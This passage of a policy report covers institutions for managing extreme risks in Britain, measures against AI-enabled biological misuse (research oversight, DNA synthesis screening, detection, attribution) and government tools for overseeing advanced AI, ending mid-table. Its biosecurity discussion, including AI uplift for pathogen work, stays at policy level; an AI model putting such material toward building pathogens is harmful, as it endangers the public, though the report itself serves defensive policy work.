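The Lords committee doubted that a new minister for resilience would help. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told it that such a minister would lack money and power for the same reasons that prevention does. He said no minister of the right rank would persuade the prime minister and the chancellor to spend more on a possible future problem when they were worried about a current one.

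The committee instead proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any ministry and headed by a government chief risk officer. It would set standards, audit departments and publish independent analysis. MPs renewed the call in 2022. In a report quoted in Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*, they said that no one in government was responsible for forming an overall view of risks that affect the whole system.

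In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a similar body, but one created by an act of Parliament. It would advise all four governments in the United Kingdom, assess how ready they were and recommend what capabilities they needed. Hallett introduced this proposal with the words "most importantly" in the Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* statement. The Inquiry wanted an interim version within a year, before Parliament passed the act.

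| Recommendation | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| Lords, 2021: restore a ministerial committee on threats and hazards | Accepted, with a new committee in place by March 2022 |
| Lords, 2021: create the new office and chief risk officer | Deferred until after two other reviews |
| Lords, 2021: set a spending target for resilience | Agreed with investing in principle and promised further work |
| Lords, 2021: hold a yearly debate in Parliament on the risk assessment | Accepted |
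| Lords, 2021: create a joint committee of both Houses | Welcomed scrutiny by any such committee |
| Inquiry, 2024: have one ministerial committee, chaired by the prime minister or deputy | Set up a single committee, chaired by the senior Cabinet Office minister |
| Inquiry, 2024: abolish lead departments for whole-system emergencies | Kept them, with a stronger Cabinet Office |
| Inquiry, 2024: create an independent statutory body | Agreed with independent scrutiny in principle, but had not chosen a mechanism by April 2025 |

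The government readily accepted committees run by ministers but put off bodies that ministers would not control. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) justifies this caution by warning that a new office could weaken the accountability of the people who manage the risks. A department whose plan had passed an outside review could blame the reviewers if the plan failed.

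But that argument is stronger against an office that approves plans than against one that only inspects them and publishes its findings. Ministers were still undecided three years later. Baroness Twycross (2025) told the Lords in January that the government needed time to find the best mechanism and to win support in all four nations. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, was more critical. In April, three months before the Inquiry's deadline for an interim body, the Cabinet Office's *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* (2025) again referred the question to a wider review of resilience.

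#### Parliaments and auditors

Parliaments can question ministers from outside government, but they don't always do so. Pickles told the Lords committee that Parliament's last report on pandemic risk had come out more than a decade earlier. The usual Commons committees each follow one department, so a risk that spans several may not be examined by any of them. The proposed joint committee would have covered such risks, and the Lords wanted it to see the classified risk assessment.

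Some countries have given the job to a commissioner for future generations. Israel's parliament created one in 2001, appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law that established the post. Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 but made the post subordinate to a general ombudsman from 2012. Wales has kept its commissioner, whom ministers appoint and fund under a 2015 act. Public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations but can decline to follow them for a good reason. None of the three offices focused mainly on extreme risks.

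Auditors tend to be harder to remove because governments need them for other work. Britain's National Audit Office can demand documents from departments and reports to Parliament, but it cannot question the merits of a policy. It can therefore more easily report that a department has not carried out its pandemic plan than that the government planned for the wrong kind of pandemic. Its report on preparedness for COVID-19 also came after the pandemic had begun.

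### The three lines of defence

These designs can work together. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, set out a combination based on risk management in private companies:

1. **Departments own and manage the risks.** Eight small units would add expertise, including an AI unit in the business department and a biological security unit in the health department.
2. **A chief risk officer sets standards and challenges the departments.** The officer could assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response.
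3. **An independent institute audits the system.** It would sit outside government and advise on whether the first two lines were doing their jobs.

The three lines would cost about £4.1 million a year, half of it for the departmental units. A further £4.14 million a year would let the chief risk officer pay for initial improvements. The AI estimate now looks very small. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's evidence to the Lords committee, budgeted £260,000 a year for an AI unit of three officials, and the AI Security Institute now receives about 250 times as much.

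Three lines protect better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each line misses 20% of the serious gaps in a plan. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of the gaps (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. If all three use the same official scenario, they may miss the same gaps, and close to 20% could get through. Before 2020, three sets of officials who assumed that the next pandemic would resemble influenza would have given little more protection than one.

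For this reason, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two other organisations, treats the separation of the second and third lines as fundamental and says that the chief risk officer should not own any risks. The Lords proposal was weaker here, because a single office would have set the standards and then audited departments against them. That office could catch a department ignoring a standard, but might not notice that the standard itself was wrong. The Cabinet Office's current role raises a similar problem, because it helps to write the plans for catastrophic risks and also has to challenge them.

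Some roles also overlap in Ord's version. The chief risk officer would carry out the institute's recommendations and report to a committee chaired by the institute's head, who would then be auditing work they had helped direct. The institute could also raise its own money, and Ord told the Lords that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million to the new arrangements. Private money would protect the institute from a hostile minister, but might give donors some influence over which risks it examined. It would be safer for Parliament to fund the institute, as it does the National Audit Office.

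The three lines model, which Ord calls best practice in industry, has a poor record in banking. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who were making money. A government could easily repeat this mistake by appointing a chief risk officer who is too junior to challenge cabinet ministers.

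### An example: AI-enabled biological misuse

Many officials have a part in managing the risk that somebody uses an AI model to help make a dangerous pathogen. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) gave the US Senate a list of measures, some for the large computing centres where companies train AI, some for the models, and some for companies that make synthetic DNA. In Britain, the health department would also have to deal with an outbreak, and the Home Office is responsible for counterterrorism.

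Ord's two separate units, one for AI and one for biology, would leave a gap when a danger involves both, because each unit could see it as the other's responsibility. The first step is therefore to make one person or body responsible for such dangers.

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is probably the best choice for the first line. It oversees the AI Security Institute and issues the guidance on synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check who their customers are and what they order, so it can act on both AI models and biological materials. The Home Office would still watch for attackers, and the health department would still prepare for an outbreak, but the science department would have to keep one plan covering all of this work and answer for any gaps.

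However, this department also promotes the AI and biotechnology industries, so it may be slow to accept that a product is dangerous. The Home Office has less of a conflict of interest but also less technical knowledge. A government could reasonably make either department responsible, as long as it chose only one.

The **second line** would be the Cabinet Office, or a chief risk officer if there were one. It would set a standard that several departments had to meet together. For example, when government testers find that a model gives real help with a step in making a pathogen, the officials responsible for synthesis screening and disease surveillance might have to be told within a week. The second line would also question the owner's assumptions. If the plan covered only models that companies run on their own computers, the second line would ask what happens when a similar model is free to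 download. If the Home Office wanted to keep a finding secret but the health department wanted to warn laboratories, the second line would bring them together and take the dispute to ministers if necessary.

The third line, an independent auditor, could pick five past findings and trace who received each one, when, and what they did. It could also place test orders with DNA makers to see whether their checks worked. It would report to Parliament, with the dangerous details in a classified annex.

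The auditor's staff would need security clearance, a requirement governments can overlook. Ian Lisk, who chaired a group of public bodies that reviews Britain's assessment of natural hazards, told the Lords committee that some of the group's agencies lacked the clearance to review the whole process. An auditor without clearance could inspect the synthesis rules but not the intelligence or test results that show whether the rules are adequate.

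### Seven criteria from New Zealand

Boyd and Wilson listed seven reasons governments handle extreme risks badly, and used each to derive a quality that the body responsible for these risks should have.

| The body should be | Because | A question to ask about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Officials tend to plan for the last disaster | Does it look for dangers with no precedent? |
| Central | Departments cannot rank one another's risks | Can it compare all the risks and shift effort between them? |
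| Coordinating | Most measures need several departments or countries | Can it get them to act together? |
| Apolitical | Elections interrupt long projects | Would its work survive a change of government? |
| Transparent | Secrecy hides mistakes | Can outsiders check its evidence? |
| Adaptive | Technology changes faster than institutions | Does it change its methods and stop outdated programmes? |
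| Accountable | Often nobody answers for a risk that crosses departments | Is there a named person who does? |

Boyd and Wilson compared eight possible designs for New Zealand and preferred a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, working with a select committee. An existing team in the prime minister's department was close to decision-makers but not transparent. In 2021 the public could not see its register, which reportedly contained 42 risks. A "ministry for the future" would bring experts together but would have no more authority than other ministries. Peter Gluckman, New Zealand's former chief science adviser, and Anne Bardsley proposed giving oversight to the Auditor-General, but Boyd and Wilson worried that extreme risks would get too little attention among an auditor's many other duties.

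The criteria are a useful checklist, but they conflict with one another. A body close enough to the prime minister to be central will struggle to stay apolitical, and moving it further away may leave it with little influence. Boyd and Wilson's preference for a commissioner also rests partly on the argument that a new office could have all seven qualities "by design", but the same could be said of almost any proposed institution.

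Boyd and Wilson's own examples from New Zealand are less encouraging. Governments seem to have sometimes ignored the parliamentary commissioner for the environment, the closest existing model. A series of reports on risk from the chief science adviser's office ended when Gluckman's term ended and the government changed. An unsupportive government left a public health advisory committee powerless, even though it had a basis in law. Boyd and Wilson respond by asking for guaranteed funding and fixed reporting duties. These may matter more to a body's survival than some of the seven criteria.

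### Would a central unit only add reports?

A central unit with no budget or powers may just produce more documents for departments to ignore. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat's history supports this objection, since the Secretariat could press departments to act but could not compel them. Letwin's argument about ministers also applies to officials, because a chief risk officer who cannot affect the budget has little to offer a department that would rather spend its money elsewhere.

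The objection is weaker against a unit with even modest powers. The Welsh arrangement suggests one such power, requiring departments to reply publicly to recommendations and explain any they reject. This costs little and leaves the decision with the minister, so it largely avoids the government's worry about accountability. Departments could still give empty replies, but a later inquiry would have a record of who rejected the advice and the reasons they gave.

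Influence over funding would have more effect. Sir John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, suggested to the Lords committee that some funding could depend on a risk's position on the national risk register. That would give departments a reason to take the register seriously, but also a reason to exaggerate their risks. And because the register gives the same top score to every risk above a certain severity, the formula could not favour the deadliest ones.

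A better option would be to let the central unit comment on departments' spending bids before the Treasury decides, and to give it a small fund for measures that benefit several departments but none would buy alone. A fund of £50 million could cover half the cost of the air filtration programme in the earlier example. The health, education and transport departments could then split the other £50 million in proportion to their expected savings, paying £20 million, £17 million and £13 million respectively. Each would save about three times what it paid.

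## Preventing biological catastrophes

A department in charge of biological risk still has to choose which measures to pay for, and that choice depends partly on how much AI has changed the threat. Experts disagreed about this in 2025, and some better evidence has appeared since.

### How far AI raises the risk

In 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that AI tools could help design simple biological molecules but not a new virus, and that making anything in a laboratory was still difficult. RAND researchers were more worried. They argued that people overstate how much hands-on skill an attacker needs, and found that leading AI models could accurately guide a user through rebuilding a known virus. The two disagree less than they seem to, because the National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for designing proteins and genes, while RAND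 tested general-purpose chatbots.

Newer research has made part of the National Academies' conclusion out of date. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the journal *Science* published a study in August 2026 in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

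Evidence on whether chatbots help novices varies by task. In Active Site's trial of 153 novices, access to AI models did not significantly improve their laboratory work. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, later read the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. The trial is less reassuring as a result, because newer models may give better advice.

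AI already helps much more with work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks. The best model scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Automation could narrow the gap between work on a computer and work in a laboratory. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested over 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein by about 40%, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

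Trials of novices may also miss the people who gain most from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could benefit more than a novice, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. States gain less in relative terms, since they already employ experts.

Officials will probably never have up-to-date trial results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of over 50 experts, where one participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Governments can cope with this delay by deciding in advance which results would trigger which actions. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts at a workshop in Paris favoured such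 "if–then" thresholds. For example, a government could decide that if novices with AI do twice as well in a laboratory trial as those without it, DNA suppliers must tighten their customer checks within a month.

### Oversight of high-risk research

The earliest chance to prevent a biological disaster is to stop an experiment that could create a dangerous organism. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order suspending federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, sets permanent rules:

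| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | None |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Possible after review by an independent body |
| Research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or person of concern | None |
| Other research abroad that could pose a threat, in countries with inadequate oversight | Possible after a risk assessment |

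Earlier American rules relied heavily on lists of pathogens, which cannot include organisms nobody has made yet. Coverage under the new policy depends instead on what an experiment could lead to and whether the result could seriously harm public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy covers mirror organisms, for instance, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

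The disadvantage is vagueness. Research has the "potential" to be dangerous if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and two panels of experts could easily disagree about what that means, whereas a scientist checking a list gets the same answer every time.

Scientists must assess their own projects before applying for money and throughout the work. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they have to stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency.

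Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to give research institutions detailed guidance, but they do not appear to have published it by early December. The May 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system exist. The delay therefore keeps dangerous work suspended, but it also holds up projects that the review body might have approved.

The policy's main gap is private funding. It applies only to scientists, institutions and agencies that use federal funds, and the government accepts that it would need a new law to stop such research nationwide. Britain and the EU have no equivalent ban, but British public funders ask applicants to consider how others could misuse their results, and the EU's research programme has a similar check.

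#### Lost science or too much risk?

Many infectious disease researchers oppose the American policy. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which thinks the policy's broad definitions will shut down work needed to deal with future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer buildings and better training. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

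Supporters of tighter limits think some experiments should never be done, even in the best laboratories. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the decision to make individual scientists responsible and argued that no list could cover everything biology might produce. He expects the policy to rule out experiments like those that made bird flu more dangerous to people.

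The disagreement is largely about how likely an experiment is to cause a pandemic and how much it helps to prevent one. Nobody has measured either well. If an experiment had a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that cost the United States $16 trillion, the estimate for COVID-19, its expected cost to the country would be $160 million. Very few experiments could be worth that much. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected cost would be $1.6 million, which a useful contribution to a vaccine could easily justify.

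Segal's proposal would lower the first number, so it works well for moderate-risk experiments. It works less well for the most dangerous ones, because training does not eliminate human error and a published result can help someone with a worse laboratory. The penalties could also discourage work the policy allows. A scientist with $1 million a year in federal grants who sees a 5% chance of a five-year ban faces an expected loss of $250,000, and may choose another subject.

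The review body must report on its recommendations every year. If it rejects few projects but applications fall sharply in whole areas of virology, the researchers' fears will look justified. If applications stay steady and reviewers often require safer methods, the supporters will have the better case.

### Laboratory safety

Approved research can still go wrong, so laboratories have safety rules meant to keep pathogens inside through protective equipment, sealed rooms, training and inspection. These rules also make theft harder.

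In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and later investigations linked it to an accidental release from a military biological weapons programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the US Defense Department mistakenly shipped live anthrax bacteria to other laboratories for years, and that unlicensed American laboratories have operated until someone discovered them by chance.

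The United States regulates possession of certain listed pathogens and toxins by law, but many of its other safety rules are conditions of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, introduced its guidelines for work with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) nearly 50 years ago. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards, reduce paperwork for low-risk work and give each institution's safety committee a stronger role. The public could comment until 19 October.

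British and EU safety law is broader in one respect, because it covers private as well as publicly funded laboratories. The Health and Safety Executive can inspect them in Britain, while EU countries enforce common minimum rules through their own inspectors. But legal requirements alone do not reveal laboratories whose owners never register them.

High-security laboratories are expensive and may still not work properly. Britain plans to invest over £1 billion in a network of national biosecurity centres, partly to rebuild its animal health laboratory at Weybridge. In the United States, a Department of Agriculture review of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility questioned $75.8 million in costs and called for repairs so that the facility's most secure areas could properly house animals.

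Safety rules are hard to evaluate because a rise in reported accidents may mean either that safety has worsened or that staff have become more honest. Regulators can learn more from unannounced inspections and from reports of near misses, provided that staff do not lose their jobs for reporting them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can buy custom-made DNA and RNA from suppliers, or print their own with benchtop machines. In synthesis screening, suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, then fill, delay or refuse the order. This can stop someone who has a harmful design from physically making it, whether or not AI helped them obtain the design.

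In April 2024, the US government released its first framework requiring screening as a condition of federal research money, described on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page. In May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027.

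Scientists who receive federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists among the policy's strengths that NIST will test suppliers and software instead of relying on companies' own assurances.

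Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified support in interviews reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back or exchange them, but the policy does not require it.

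The largest gap in the rules is that they don't cover private buyers. Suppliers that serve both private buyers and those the rules cover may decide to screen everybody, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every supplier selling to American customers and require audits and test attacks.

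Support for such a law is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of a June open letter, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies. Responsible suppliers would benefit because their competitors could no longer save money by skipping the checks. The AI companies had little to lose by supporting the law, since most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers.

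Britain has published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers, and in July 2025 its government left open the option of making it law. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its draft Biotech Act, but EU laws often take two years or more to pass. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

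This would not reach suppliers that do not need the American market. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes adding screening to the agenda for US–China talks on AI. The idea is realistic because screening does not require either country to slow its AI development.

No public record shows how many attacks screening has prevented, so its supporters rely on tests. In October 2025, researchers reported that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned proteins in computer-based tests. Screening companies had sent out fixes before the study appeared. This suggests that suppliers can repair their software quickly, and that a one-time certificate will soon be out of date.

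Governments could borrow a biosecurity funder's targets for 2030. The targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) are for over 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The funder also wants ordinary customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily.

If 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% of those passed the tests, 72% would catch a dangerous order. An attacker needs only one supplier that fails, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

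### Sensitive data and AI design tools

Screening happens after somebody has a design, so governments could also limit the data and software that help people produce one. Specialised AI tools learn from biological data, so developers can leave the most dangerous data out of training, and data owners can share it only with approved researchers.

Many of these tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Researchers examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 61.5% of the ones they considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Nobody can recall software once people have downloaded it, so controls will do the most good for tools and data that do not exist yet.

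Excluding dangerous data from an AI model's training gives only limited protection. The developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, left out viruses known to infect people. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability through further training. Data controls can therefore slow people down, but governments should not rely on them to stop misuse.

American policy mostly leaves this area unregulated. The July research policy allows purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The ordinary research rules apply once scientists propose to make an AI-designed organism.

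Two bills from September 2026 would treat biotechnology and genetic data as critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. They would mainly protect databases from hackers and foreign governments, which is worthwhile but does not address which data about pathogens scientists should publish. European privacy law has the same limitation, because it protects people's genetic information but does not protect the public from dangerous research data.

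British officials were still working on policy for biological data in mid-2025, although the AI Security Institute already tests whether advanced models could help with biological misuse. The duties of general AI developers are a separate matter from those of developers of specialised biological tools, who often work at universities with no safety team.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests tiered access, in which anyone can use low-risk tools but only users with a verified identity and purpose can use the most capable ones. No good estimate of the cost exists. Much of it would fall on small research groups, so a government that wants tiered access would probably have to run the verification service itself.

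### Early detection

If prevention fails, the resulting outbreak is easier to stop while it is small. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected nine days sooner is an eighth of the size.

Doctors usually test for diseases they already suspect. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Health agencies can use it on samples from hospital patients or on sewage, which contains traces from thousands of people whether or not they feel ill.

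Sewage testing has a good record with at least one disease. In 2022, routine tests in London found poliovirus before doctors had diagnosed anyone with paralysis, and health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to children aged one to nine. Polio was already known and had a vaccine, so officials would have less to act on if they detected a new virus.

British hospitals have used metagenomics in intensive care to identify respiratory infections in hours instead of days. In 2025 the government planned to expand this testing from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30, and to turn trial sewage monitoring into a regular service. The United States has had a national sewage monitoring programme since 2020, but local participation is voluntary. A revised EU directive requires health and water authorities to agree what to look for in sewage. Member states have until July 2027 to put the directive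 into national law.

False alarms can ruin a detection system. The American BioWatch programme, which looks for biological attacks in cities, has often reacted to harmless natural microbes, and officials lost trust in it. When attacks are rare, even a test with a low false alarm rate will produce mostly false alarms. A city that runs 30 tests a day with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 will have about 11 false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once a century, the city will have about 1,100 false alarms for every true one.

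A second, different test on each positive sample would remove most false positives. It would also help to decide beforehand what officials will do at each level of confidence, such as collecting more samples after one signal and warning hospitals after two. In many countries, the main gap is this step between the laboratory result and the decision. If the responsible agency has no plan for a new virus, detecting it early in sewage won't speed up the response.

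### Attribution as a deterrent

Attribution means working out where a pathogen came from and who is responsible. A government may decide against a biological attack if it expects investigators to trace it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as part of a wider strategy in which prevention, detection and response all make an attack less attractive.

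American, British and European laws already make biological attacks a crime, so the difficulty is proving who caused an outbreak. After the Sverdlovsk accident, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind from a military plant. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States infected 22 people and killed five, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million. The FBI named a government scientist as the culprit nearly seven years later, after his death.

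The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group, believes the country has improved since 2001 but is still not fully ready to identify the next attacker. It also warns that AI could design agents that existing methods cannot trace, although AI may also help investigators.

Records from DNA suppliers would give investigators another source of evidence. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published in June, argues that suppliers should keep these records so that investigators can trace a threat that got past screening. It also argues that knowing about the records would deter some attackers.

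Britain's Microbial Forensics Consortium brings together ten laboratories that try to distinguish natural outbreaks from accidents and attacks. It started with just over £1 million, and the government planned another £1 million for research. This is very little money for work that would be useful after any outbreak of unknown origin. Forensics can deter attackers who fear being caught, but it has little effect on those who expect to die or want the credit. A wrong finding could also be dangerous if it led one country to blame another for a natural outbreak.

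### Choosing among the measures

| Measure | Natural outbreak | Accident | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research oversight | Little effect, and may slow useful science | Strong | Some, by limiting dangerous materials and knowledge |
| Laboratory safety | Little | Strong | Some, mainly against theft and insiders |
| Synthesis screening | None | Little | Strong against people without their own supply |
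| Data and tool controls | None | Little | Some, mainly for future tools |
| Early detection | Strong | Strong | Strong if the disease spreads between people |
| Attribution | Helps to establish the cause | Encourages care | Deters some attackers |

Early detection is the only measure that helps substantially with all three causes, so it is a sensible foundation for a government that cannot say which is most likely. But the next pound may be better spent on something else. In a hypothetical country, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% from nature, 0.2% from accidents and 0.3% from attacks. A £500 million detection system cuts each of these by a fifth, for a total reduction of 0.3 percentage points. A £50 million screening system halves only the chance from attacks, a reduction of 0.15 points. Screening therefore removes half as much risk as detection in total, but five times as much per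 pound.

The best safeguards also depend on the attacker. Screening works best against a lone person who has to buy materials from strangers. An employee of a respected laboratory may pass every customer check, so laboratory security and alert colleagues matter more. Attribution and treaties are among the few measures that have any effect against a state with its own scientists and suppliers. A government that spent everything on screening because AI might help amateurs would do little to stop laboratory insiders or states.

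Similarly, Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which help whether a pandemic is natural or man-made.

### Is Britain's strategy working?

Britain's Biological Security Strategy of 2023 combines most of these measures. It aims to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030 and sets 15 outcomes, each with at least one responsible department or official body. The government reported on the first two years in July 2025. Most of the achievements it listed were things officials had launched, published or scoped, and these do not show whether the country is safer.

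| What the government reported | What that establishes | What would be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A "Biothreats Radar" to bring warnings together | Officials had a prototype in May 2025 | How many days' warning it gave of real outbreaks |
| Guidance on synthesis screening | Suppliers know what the government wants | The share that follow it, and the results of test orders |
| Faster diagnosis in intensive care | The method works in some hospitals | How many of the planned 30 trusts use it, and whether patients are isolated sooner |
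| A forensics consortium | Ten laboratories are working together | Their scores in blind tests on engineered and natural samples |

The radar shows why the wording of a commitment matters. The minister's foreword counted its development among the promises already kept, but the outcome the strategy set was a real-time system "assured by experts", and full operation across the United Kingdom was still an aim for the following year. Aims like expanding to "up to 30" hospital trusts are also hard to fail, since expanding to 11 would meet them.

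The government has a better measuring system, a framework with numerical indicators for every outcome. It promised to update the framework each year but kept it internal. Publishing the indicators that reveal no secrets would let Parliament see which outcomes had stalled. The 12-month aims in the 2025 report fell due in July 2026, so members of Parliament can now ask about each one.

Outside reviewers can look for commitments that have disappeared from official reports without announcement. Christopher East of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American think tank, has written an independent review of the strategy's implementation, introduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2023 the Council called the strategy an important step but said it would need "sustained attention on implementation", and ministers find it harder to dismiss a reviewer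 as hostile if that reviewer supported the original plan.

The government keeps some of the work secret for national security reasons, so only an auditor with security clearance could check whether the classified projects exist and are effective.

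## Preventing catastrophes from advanced AI

Biological safeguards mostly control physical things, such as pathogens, laboratories and DNA orders. An AI model is software, which people can copy quickly, so governments have to work mainly through the companies that build the most capable models. The table lists governments' eight main tools from least to most coercive.

| Tool | What a state needs | Use in late 2026 |
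|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes | Skilled testers and access to models | Britain, the United States and several other countries |
| Voluntary commitments | Enough influence to get companies to sign | White House accord; EU code of practice |
| Disclosure duties and whistleblower protection | A law, penalties and an office that reads the reports | EU and California; New York from January 2027 |
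| Access before release | Secure computers and staff with security clearance | United States, on a voluntary basis |
| External audit | A standard to audit against and enough qualified auditors | Six companies have promised to hire auditors |
| Liability and insurance | Courts that can trace harm to a developer, and insurers willing to cover it | Ordinary law, with bills in Congress on AI agents |
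| Licensing | A test that separates safe models from unsafe ones | Neither the United States nor the EU |
| Limits on computing power or development | Records of chips and data centres, and help from other countries | American export controls on chips |

Many countries are not ready to use the stronger tools. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

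### Testing institutes

State testing institutes look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in AI models so that developers can fix them before criminals or hostile states find them. The British and American institutes depend on companies' cooperation, and these arrangements can be fragile. In May 2026 Google and Microsoft agreed to give the American centre early access to their models, but the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

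More money and better access would not remove the scientific limits of testing. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a clean result may only mean that the testers did not try the right thing. Semafor's *View*, a commentary on American testing, notes that few people expect anyone to certify a model as "safe", partly because safety tests rely on lessons from past mistakes. An institute could increase risk if companies presented a few weeks of testing as proof that a model was harmless.

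### Voluntary commitments

Governments can get voluntary commitments quickly because such commitments don't require legislation. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

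The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the ones listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
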